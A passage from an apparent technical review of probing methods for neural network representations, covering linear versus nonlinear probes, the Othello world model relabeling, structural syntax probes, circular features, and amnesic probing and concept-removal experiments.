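There may still be a practical reason to prefer the rank-1 probe to an MLP. Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine changes to 29-dimensional vectors from Pythia 70M and retrained each probe after every change. The rank-1 probe averaged an AUROC of 0.985 and varied by only 0.001 between coordinate systems. An MLP with a similar number of weights averaged 0.848 and varied by 0.19. Since the MLP family can compute the same functions in every coordinate system, the variation must come from training, so it is a good argument only against MLPs trained this way and not against the whole family.

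Training can break the symmetry for linear probes too, because a penalty on squared weights favors large activations, as the nuclear norm does. If a change of coordinates shrinks the activation that carries grammatical number, the penalized probe will not increase its weight enough to compensate, and its predictions will change. Lee and Kondor used such a penalty, but the AUROC of their linear probes varied by less than 0.001 across 20 coordinate systems. The effect could be much larger for a property that a model stores in very small activations.

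Rotations are an exception, because they do not change the size of the weights. If a layer's only symmetries were rotations, the usual weight penalty would be harmless, but many more families would also pass the test, including some that use the length of the vector. There is even less symmetry inside an MLP block, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons would change what it computes. A researcher who probes individual neurons there has good reason to use a method that depends on the coordinates.

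### Does the architecture make linear probes right?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* argues that linear probes succeed because transformers pass information through two linear maps. These are the output layer and the part of an attention head that determines what the head copies from a word, rather than how much weight the word gets. The paper assumes a decoder-only transformer in which each layer adds its output to a running vector and the same weights apply at every position.

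Its main theorem is about "communicable" features. A feature *f* assigns a value to each context, such as whether the text is about France. To be communicable, it must have the same value in at least two different contexts, and it must be linearly decodable. For the output matrix *U*, this means that there are weights φ and a function *g* such that

φ · *U h*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*)) for every context *c*.

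By the theorem, the part of *h*(*c*) relevant to such a feature lies in a subspace that does not change with the context. The proof combines φ and *U* into a single vector *w*, so the left side becomes *w*·*h*(*c*). If two contexts have the same feature value, *w*·*h* is the same for both, and their vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*. All the relevant information therefore lies along the fixed direction *w*.

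This is correct, but linear decodability is part of the definition. The theorem shows that if a linear function recovers a feature in every context, then the same direction works in every context. It does not show that any particular feature is linearly decodable, which is what a researcher with a linear probe wants to know. (The definition also needs *g* to give different values different numbers. Otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable.)

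The output matrix adds little to the condition, because if *U* has rank *d*, any linear probe on the last layer is equivalent to some choice of φ, whether or not the model uses that combination of scores. But the theorem also requires exactly the same score in every context that has the same feature value, which is stricter than a probe needs. A probe for France only has to put its score on the correct side of a threshold.

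The paper's experiment with a nonlinear output layer is more informative. The researchers trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders, and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the vectors entering the MLP reached only about 20%. In some runs, the number embeddings happened to form a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A linear output layer with 95% accuracy would have been a successful linear probe. A model can therefore solve a task without making the answer linearly decodable if a nonlinear component reads the vectors. This supports the architectural bottleneck principle more directly than it supports linear probes in general, because most transformers have an MLP in every layer.

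The paper also tests whether a feature keeps the same direction in different contexts. It predicts that the vector for the word "France" points in the direction the model uses for texts about France that never name it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Using only the vectors of the class names, with no labeled examples, the best attention head in Llama 3 8B sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84% accuracy. It reached 63% on six authors and 52% on six emotions. These scores are well above chance, but they are inflated if the researchers used the same examples to choose the best of the model's 1,024 heads. The results suggest that many features have fairly stable directions, but that the directions of some vary a lot between contexts.

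How much support the argument gives to a linear probe depends on what reads the vector.

| What reads the vector | How it reads | Does the theorem cover it? | Probe that copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Linear scores and a softmax | Yes, for linearly decodable features | Linear |
| Attention head, choosing what to copy | Linear map to a few dimensions | Yes, for linearly decodable features | Linear, with limited rank |
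| Attention head, choosing its weights | Products of linear scores and a softmax | No | Attentional |
| MLP block | Nonlinear | No | MLP |

Normalization complicates all four rows, because transformers usually rescale a vector before a component reads it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* proves that a feature's direction stays fixed under this rescaling, but the feature's strength then depends on the size of the other activations.

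The paper's limitations exclude the computation of attention weights and other nonlinear gating. Syntax may matter there, since an attention head could use it to select which words to combine. At a middle layer, all the components except the output layer may take the same vector as input, and the architecture doesn't determine which of them needs the information that "walk" is a verb.

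## What linear decodability shows about a representation

Architectural arguments don't settle which probe suits a middle layer, but linear probes often work there. If a linear probe accurately predicts grammatical number, then number is linearly decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations recovers it. Researchers often go further and say that the model represents number linearly, meaning that it stores number as a direction or a flat subspace of its activations. Neither claim implies the other. A property can be linearly decodable from an untrained network, and a model can store a property in a simple, regular form that no linear probe can decode.

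### Why random features are easy to read

In the same-sign example, a random layer can make agreement linearly decodable. No linear probe can tell from *a* and *b* alone whether they match. Suppose the pair first passes through a layer of twelve ReLU units with random weights. The four possible inputs become four vectors of twelve numbers, which are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe can then assign any scores to the four inputs, so it can detect agreement perfectly. It could also learn any other labeling of the inputs, even though the random layer has learned nothing about any of these labelings.

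Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from a general version of this result. A random feature is a function ψ(*x*) of the input whose parameters nobody trained. Suppose that a property *z* equals a weighted average over all possible random features:

*z*(*x*) = average of β ψ(*x*),

where each feature has its own weight β. A network with *d* random features contains a sample of *d* of these functions. A linear probe can use the same weights to compute the average over the sample, and its error shrinks as the sample grows:

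expected squared error ≤ *K*²*S*²/*d*

Here *K* is the largest value a feature can take, and *S*² is the average squared weight, which is small for smooth properties and large for jagged ones. Doubling the network's width halves the bound, so a linear probe on a wide enough network can recover almost any smooth property, whether or not training contributed to this.

The theorem guarantees only that good weights exist. Training has to find them from a limited number of labeled examples, and a penalty on large weights may rule them out. The width a network needs in practice is an empirical question.

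### A stricter definition and three tests

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a linear world model. Let *z* be a list of properties, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The activations are a linear world model of *z* if

*f*(*x*) = *Wz*(*x*) + μ + ε(*x*),

where μ is a constant vector and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with *z* and has at most σ² times the variance of *Wz*. If σ² is zero, the activations contain nothing but the properties. If σ² is large, the definition allows almost anything, so being a linear world model is a matter of degree.

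They propose three diagnostics. Reverse predictivity does the reverse of a probe: it uses linear regression to predict the activations from the properties, and measures the share of the activations' variance that the prediction explains. Ivanova and colleagues would call this regression an encoder. Suppose a vector has 1,000 numbers with equal variance. Two are the properties, and the other 998 are unrelated to them. A linear probe recovers the properties perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 0.002.

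That score has a ceiling because two properties can account for at most two dimensions. The ceiling is the share of variance in the first two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues report both the raw score and the score as a fraction of the ceiling. In the example, the score and the ceiling are both 0.002, so the fraction is 1, and a reader who saw only the fraction would badly overestimate how much of the vector the properties account for.

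Spectral concentration tests whether the properties coincide with the main directions of variation. The researcher takes as many leading principal components as there are properties and averages the fraction of each component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains. For the last diagnostic, transfer, the researcher trains a linear probe under one condition and tests it under another. Low scores on these diagnostics rule out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but high scores do not prove that one exists.

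### A simulation with known answers

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the diagnostics on a small network whose inputs they controlled completely. They drew random points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results into a network with one hidden layer. In one version, the network kept its random initial weights. In the others, they trained it together with a linear readout to recover the two coordinates, with or without a penalty on large weights.

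The untrained network was almost perfectly decodable by a width of about 100. The table compares the three versions at a width of 1,024.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained, no penalty | Trained, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the two numbers that a linear probe explains | about 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverse predictivity | about 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Share of variance in the top two components | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
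| Spectral concentration | 0.71 | close to 1 | 1.00 |

Unlike a linear probe, reverse predictivity can distinguish these networks. A readout needs large weights to use a direction in which the activations barely vary, so the penalty on large weights pushes the network toward encoding the two numbers in the directions where its activations vary most.

Two of the diagnostics became less useful as the network grew wider. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.31 at width 64 and 0.71 at width 1,024. In the transfer test, where the probe was trained near the center of the square and tested farther out, the untrained network did nearly as well as the trained ones at large widths. BERT Base and ELMo have vectors about that wide, so language models could have the same problem.

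The fraction of the ceiling is hard to compare between settings. The untrained network's reverse predictivity of about 0.2 is roughly 0.8 of its ceiling, while no pretrained model in the paper exceeds 0.53. This is probably because the simulated network receives only the two numbers as input, while the pretrained models also respond to many other things.

### From vision models to language models

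All the pretrained models that Kutluozen and colleagues studied were vision models, including six vision transformers tested on drawings of four people and two animals generated from known positions. In one of the six, Meta's DINOv3-B/16, a linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions, compared with 33% in an untrained copy. Choosing the probe's weight penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained figure to 66%, so a large part of the apparent benefit of training came from how the researchers had regularized the probe. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Applying the probe to drawings in a different style lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

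The trained models had much more variance aligned with the positions than their untrained copies, but they were far from linear world models. A linear probe decoded the positions better from larger DINOv3 models, although less of those models' variance aligned with the positions. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of variance in the positions that the probe explained rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Decoding accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of a representation a property occupies.

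Kutluozen and colleagues expect the diagnostics to work unchanged on language models once a researcher specifies the set of properties. That condition is hard to meet for ordinary text, because the vector for "walk" also varies with the topic, the neighboring words and the position in the sentence. Part of speech would therefore explain little of the vector's variance even if the model stored it cleanly along one direction. A low score would rule out a linear world model of part of speech but not a linear representation in the usual sense. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration underweight properties stored in low-variance directions.

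The random-feature argument would fully explain a probe's success on a language model only if a probe on an untrained copy did about as well. In Zhang and Bowman's tagging experiment, the probe's performance on the untrained network came fairly close to its performance on the trained one only when the probe was trained on many labeled examples.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* studies a case in which a complete list of properties is available. Every sentence has the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs to choose from, so the subject, verb and object are all that varies. The paper's hypothesis is that a model binds fillers to roles. A role is a slot, such as subject, and a filler is the word in it. Each has its own vector, and multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a table of products. Adding up the tables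 for the three slots represents the sentence:

*T* = *f*(actor) ⊗ *r*(subject) + *f*(see) ⊗ *r*(verb) + *f*(chef) ⊗ *r*(object)

The researchers trained an encoder to reproduce a language model's activations at the final period as a linear function of *T*, with a weight matrix *W* and a constant. The encoder explained over 60% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and over 90% in three models built to produce or support text embeddings. Each word in a given slot adds a fixed vector, so this amounts to a reverse predictivity of at least 0.6 for the language models. The three words determine the whole sentence, so the remaining variance must come from interactions between words or from an imperfect fit.

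The encoder also yields linear probes without further training. To find the subject, the researchers approximately invert *W* with its pseudoinverse. They then multiply by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the others. This leaves only the subject's filler, which they compare with each word's filler vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single weight matrix. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones.

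This is better evidence of linear storage than a successful probe alone, because the encoder had to predict the activations themselves. The subject and object probes also use the same filler vectors, a connection that separately trained probes would not reveal. The encoder is still supervised, since it learns from words and slots that the researchers specified. The fixed sentence template is also very different from ordinary text.

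### The Othello model and its two sets of labels

A failed linear probe can mislead just as much, as the Othello model from the first section shows. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then used probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

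*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model with the relative labels "mine" and "yours". The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6 |
| Li and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.3 |
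| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nanda and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Li and colleagues had good reason to conclude that the model represented the board nonlinearly. On an untrained copy of the model, the linear probe reached 73.3% and the MLP probe 74.6%, so the MLP could not work out the board from just any record of the moves. (Nanda and colleagues report at most 37% for a linear probe on an untrained model. In the data of Li and colleagues, always guessing "empty" gives 53%, so theirs is the safer baseline.)

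The relabeling worked because determining a disc's color is an instance of the same-sign problem. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when *m* and *p* have the same sign. A linear probe may therefore decode both *m* and *p* perfectly and still be unable to decode color.

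The size of the failure fits this explanation. A linear probe can identify the empty squares, about 53% of the data, but has to guess the color of the rest. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to both linear scores for color. An MLP probe can multiply *m* by *p*, so its high score does not show that the model stores color in any form.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the relative labels succeeds even on a one-layer Othello model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

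If researchers may redefine a property until a linear probe succeeds, however, they can make almost anything linear. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and Newton's law uses the square. In Othello, labeling discs by whether they belong to the player about to move is similarly natural for the model's task, because the rules are the same for both players and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to that player.

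### Syntax trees and squared distance

The same question about squares comes up in one of the best-known linear probes. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the distances between a sentence's vectors match the distances between its words in the dependency tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe learns a matrix *B* such that

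tree distance between words *i* and *j* ≈ ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²,

where the double bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. Hewitt and Manning squared the length because it consistently worked better.

Geometry may explain why squared distances would fit a parse tree better than ordinary distances. In "they walk home today", the other three words all depend on "walk", so each is one link from "walk" and two links from the others. If ordinary distances matched these counts, "walk" would lie exactly halfway between every pair of the other words. "Home" and "today" would then both lie directly opposite "they", at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Squared distances can match the counts if "walk" is at the origin and each of the other words is one unit along its own perpendicular axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two of those words is then 1 + 1 =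 2. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) proves that any tree with *n* nodes can be placed in *n* − 1 dimensions so that squared distances equal the distances in the tree.

The map *B* is linear, but the complete probe is a degree-2 function of the activations, like the polynomial probes in the previous section. Its success supports the claim that a subspace of the activations has the geometry of a tree. A subspace of about 64 to 128 dimensions was enough.

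The recovered tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. On BERT Large, 82.5% of the links were correct. The score was 77.0% on ELMo's first layer and 59.8% on an untrained recurrent layer of the same size, while linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. Random features therefore account for some of ELMo's score, but training adds about 17 points.

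*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on web text for BERT Large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, then tested them on sentences built for the purpose. This is close to a transfer test for language, and the result was mixed. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For very deeply nested links in ordinary text, the probe did about as well as distances between the raw activations, which use no learned map. Overall, it was still much more accurate than the baselines. The probe finds real structure, but it also relies on the tendency of linked words to be close together.

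White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, argued that the linear map misses part of the syntax. They replaced the distance with one based on the radial-basis function (RBF), which has the same number of weights:

*d*² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²/2σ²),

where σ now sets the scale of the distances. On multilingual BERT, the share of correct links rose in all six languages, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

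White and colleagues' result does not support their conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. The RBF distance increases whenever the ordinary distance ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖ does, so both rank word pairs in the same order, and the minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. Using the RBF probe's learned matrix *B* with ordinary distances would therefore give exactly the same trees. A linear map that recovers the trees as well as the RBF probe does exists, but training with the linear probe's loss did not find it.

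White and colleagues suggest that the RBF probe does better because its distance levels off, so training gives most weight to pairs of nearby words, which determine the links. Their linear baseline may also be weaker because its formula omits the square that Hewitt and Manning found helpful. A gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe can thus come from the training objective, even when both use the same linear map.

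### Circles and shared directions

Some properties do not lie along a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. How well a linear probe performs on a circular representation depends on the task.

Suppose a model places the seven days at equal intervals around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe can classify the day with perfect accuracy. A linear regression for the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, explains only 66% of the variance, because Monday and Sunday are adjacent on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. Reverse predictivity also depends on how the day is described. It is 0.33 for the day's number and 1 for the sine and cosine of the day's angle. The circle is a counterexample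 to the claim that every property has its own single direction, but it lies in a flat subspace and a linear classifier can decode the day from it.

In other cases a linear classifier fails completely. A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, uses a small text classifier that detects eight properties, such as whether a text mentions food or a country. One solver trained probes on a 64-unit hidden layer. Linear probes were almost perfect for seven of the properties, but the linear probe for "country" had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while an MLP probe reached 0.99. The classifier itself detects countries with over 95% accuracy from this layer's output alone, so the layer must contain the information.

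The model in the puzzle stored "country" on the same axis as "food". The sign of the activation along that axis showed whether the text mentioned food, and a value near zero, whether positive or negative, meant that it mentioned a country. Squaring the value was enough to recover "country" almost perfectly. The puzzle doesn't show how common such arrangements are in models trained for other purposes, but it shows that ordinary-looking activations can contain a property that no linear probe can detect.

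A linear probe can fail even when the model stores a property by addition. Suppose one activation equals *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are again +1 or −1. Changing *a* from −1 to +1 adds 2 to the activation, whatever *b* is. The table compares this case with a simplified version of the puzzle.

| Activation | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + 2*b*: is *a* positive? | no | yes | no | yes |
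| Puzzle: does the text mention a country? | no | yes | yes | no |

No single threshold separates yes from no in either row. In the puzzle, the effect of "country" depends on "food", so the storage is nonlinear. In *a* + 2*b*, the storage is linear but the reading is nonlinear, because two properties share one dimension. Kutluozen and colleagues mention the same problem under superposition, where a model packs more properties into its activations than there are dimensions.

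Something similar may explain a result in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, which trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In some of them, linear probes could not fully recover the number at every position. Yet when the filler-role encoder's approximation replaced the network's state, the network produced the right output 99.97% of the time on average. The encoder is linear in the combinations of number and position, so a good linear description of the state existed even where linear probes could not fully recover the numbers.

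### Where the linear representation hypothesis stands

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store properties as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. The strong version is that every property a network uses has a linear direction. The circles contradict it, as do the spirals that other researchers found for numbers in addition problems. The weak version is only that some properties have linear directions. Many examples support it, but no counterexample can refute it, because it doesn't specify which properties have them.

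The proofs that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the last layer, where the model computes its next-token scores, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this difference. Work on factual relations partly explains which properties become linear. Relations whose members often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, tend to have a linear form, while rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive, do not.

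Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific claims, each about one model, one layer, one property and one distribution of inputs. A property is linearly represented in their sense if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that

average loss of *Wh* + *b* ≤ ε,

where *h* is the representation and ε is a tolerance that the researcher sets in advance. They treat the claim that the model uses the representation separately, and test it by intervention.

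This makes the hypothesis testable, and it would have prevented some of the confusion over Othello by treating "black" and "mine" as different properties. But the condition is only linear decodability with a stated tolerance. The untrained network in the simulation satisfies it, so meeting it is not evidence that a model learned to store anything. To support that stronger claim, a researcher should at least check that an untrained copy of the model fails the test at the same tolerance.

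## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Probe accuracy alone cannot show that a model uses a property, whatever the probe family. Researchers therefore change the activations and check whether the model's predictions change. But they often use a probe to decide what to change, so the choice of probe family affects these experiments too.

### Properties that a model has no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed models for properties that could not help with the models' training task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From MultiNLI, a large dataset, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They made similar sets in which every subject, or every object,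 was singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of MultiNLI of equal size, in which these properties vary.

They then froze each model and trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units on other sentences, split evenly between the property's two values. The table shows the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

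| Property | Varied during the model's training | Constant during the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across four kinds of model and three properties, keeping the property constant in training lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and accuracy rose slightly in two of the twelve comparisons. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with. For networks of the same kind trained on all of MultiNLI, starting from random embeddings instead lowered probe accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, whether tense had varied in training made little difference (63.8% against 63.1%).

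A model trained only on the past tense doesn't need to encode tense, but its training doesn't penalize it for doing so. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also tested a property that varied at random. They trained models to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, which is the same-sign problem again, and inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, whether they had 10 hidden units or 1,000. Their accuracy fell when the model's vectors had fewer dimensions, presumably because a small model has less room for irrelevant details.

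These experiments do not establish whether a model trained on all of MultiNLI uses tense, but they show that its probe score would be much the same either way. A linear probe would probably have had the same problem, since Köhn's linear classifiers had already recovered tense from word embeddings.

### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing the property should harm its predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT Base. They first train a linear probe for the property. Suppose it has a single weight vector *w*, scaled to length 1. They then replace every representation *h* with

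*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*,

which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *w*, so the probe now gives every word the same score. Another linear probe may still succeed by using other directions. They therefore train a new probe on *h*′, delete its direction as well, and continue until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. With *K* labels, each round deletes up to *K* directions. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Finally, they pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

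Deleting many directions could lower accuracy regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. In a second control, they added the true labels back to the altered vectors and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

The table gives results for BERT's last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

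| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
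| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy is not evidence that the model uses a property, and found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage to word prediction. But they tested only six properties, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The result for dependency labels is also weak, because the procedure deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm.

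In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had come to a more favorable view of probes. They studied a recurrent language model on sentences in which several words separate the subject from its verb. They used trained probes to predict, from the model's state just after the subject, whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then adjusted the state slightly to move the probes' prediction toward the correct answer, and ran the model on the rest of the sentence. With this change, the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%. On nonsense versions of the sentences, the figure rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

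The gain is small, at three of the 41 original sentences (7.3 points) and about 18 of the 369 nonsense versions. The researchers also supplied the correct answer through the edit. But the edit could change the model's choice of verb only if later steps of the model responded to it, so the probes had found something that affects the output.

The two studies draw different lessons about probes, but their results do not conflict. A model may use grammatical number and ignore phrase boundaries, or, as Elazar and colleagues suspect, it may finish using phrase boundaries before its last layer. The two experiments differ in how much they depend on the probe family. Ivanova and colleagues' view that any kind of probe can guide an intervention makes sense when an edit changes the output as expected. But when removing a property has no effect, the researcher has to confirm that the property is really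 gone before concluding that the model doesn't need it, and the usual check is another probe.

### What a linear removal leaves behind

In the same-sign example, no linear probe can detect whether *a* and *b* match, so INLP would stop before deleting anything. A later layer that multiplies *a* by *b* would still work, and a researcher would conclude that the model does not use agreement, even if the model's output depended entirely on it.

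Elazar and colleagues point out that INLP removes only linear information. When they removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes on later layers were still only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had apparently rebuilt the tags from information that INLP had left behind.

Another check is to use *indicator tasks*, which compare vectors directly without training a classifier. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) applies them to gender bias in BERT's vectors for words such as "captain" and "lipstick". After a linear removal method called RLACE, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance. One indicator correlates a word's original bias with the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbors. That correlation fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. Another indicator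 compares each word's similarity to career words and family words. Its score fell only from 1.17 to 1.13, where anything above 0.8 counts as high. The neighbor test is the better evidence that a nonlinear trace of the bias remains, because the second score is a weighted sum of the activations divided by the vector's length, so a linear probe should have been able to use most of the same information.

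Removal can also fail by stopping too early, leaving information that a linear probe can still recover. Many researchers delete only the one direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a small example to show why this is not enough. Suppose a model stores a property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe recovers *y* perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it reads the first copy and does not change if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs *y*, because *y* is still present in the second copy.

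Jiang trained small four-layer networks on three tasks: whether the number of ones so far is odd, how three items are ordered after a series of swaps and rotations, and how many brackets are open. The networks included transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. Jiang then deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the same layer. Probe accuracy stayed at 100% for the bracket task in the transformer's first layer and went from 98.7% to 98.8% for the odd-or-even task in Mamba's last layer. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the score changed by at most 0.02.

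Deleting more directions reversed the conclusion about whether the networks used the property. On the first two tasks, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which could be mistaken for evidence that they did not use the property. When INLP deleted more directions, the networks lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The exception was Mamba on the odd-or-even task. In one of its four training runs, the network still solved the task after 23 deletions had reduced a linear probe's accuracy to chance. It may have used a nonlinear trace of the property, which INLP cannot rule out.

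Jiang also compared layers in pretrained models that he had fine-tuned to count brackets. The table shows the accuracy lost by deleting one direction, again as a share of accuracy above chance. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Probe accuracy there | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
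| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8% | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In all three models, the probe did best at a different layer from the one where deletion did the most damage. A researcher who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene in Mamba would have picked a layer where deletion had almost no effect. The largest losses varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 points. On the other two tasks, however, probe accuracy and deletion damage both peaked in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Since deleting one direction does not remove the property, these losses show how sensitive each layer is to one direction, not how much the model relies on the property there.

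### What a removal takes away with it

A probe's direction can also reflect properties other than the one the probe was trained to predict. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even under ideal conditions, when the property has its own features and those features alone predict it perfectly.

Their proof covers probes that maximize the margin (the distance from the border to the nearest example), as those in amnesic probing do. For example, a representation could be (*p*, *m*), where *p* is positive if a sentence contains a negation word such as "never", and *m* is positive if the sentence contradicts an earlier one. There are four equally common cases.

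| Negation? | Contradiction? | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| yes | no | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| no | no | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| no | yes | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe for negation could use *p* alone and always be right, with the nearest cases at a distance of 1 from its border. A probe that uses *p* + *m* is also always right, but all four cases are √2, or about 1.41, from its border. The distance is larger because negation and contradiction go together in the two cases closest to the first probe's border. Training therefore produces the probe that uses *p* + *m*.

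Deleting that direction gives the last column. A classifier for contradiction that reads only *m* now has no information in two of the four cases, yet negation can still be read from *p* in the other two. A second round of INLP would delete *p* − *m* and leave only zeros. Amnesic probing would record a large drop in accuracy and attribute it to negation, which the classifier never used. Adding the true negation labels back would expose the error here, because negation doesn't help predict contradiction when all four cases are equally common, so accuracy would not recover. If negation and contradiction occurred together more often, the labels would restore some of the lost accuracy and partly hide the error.

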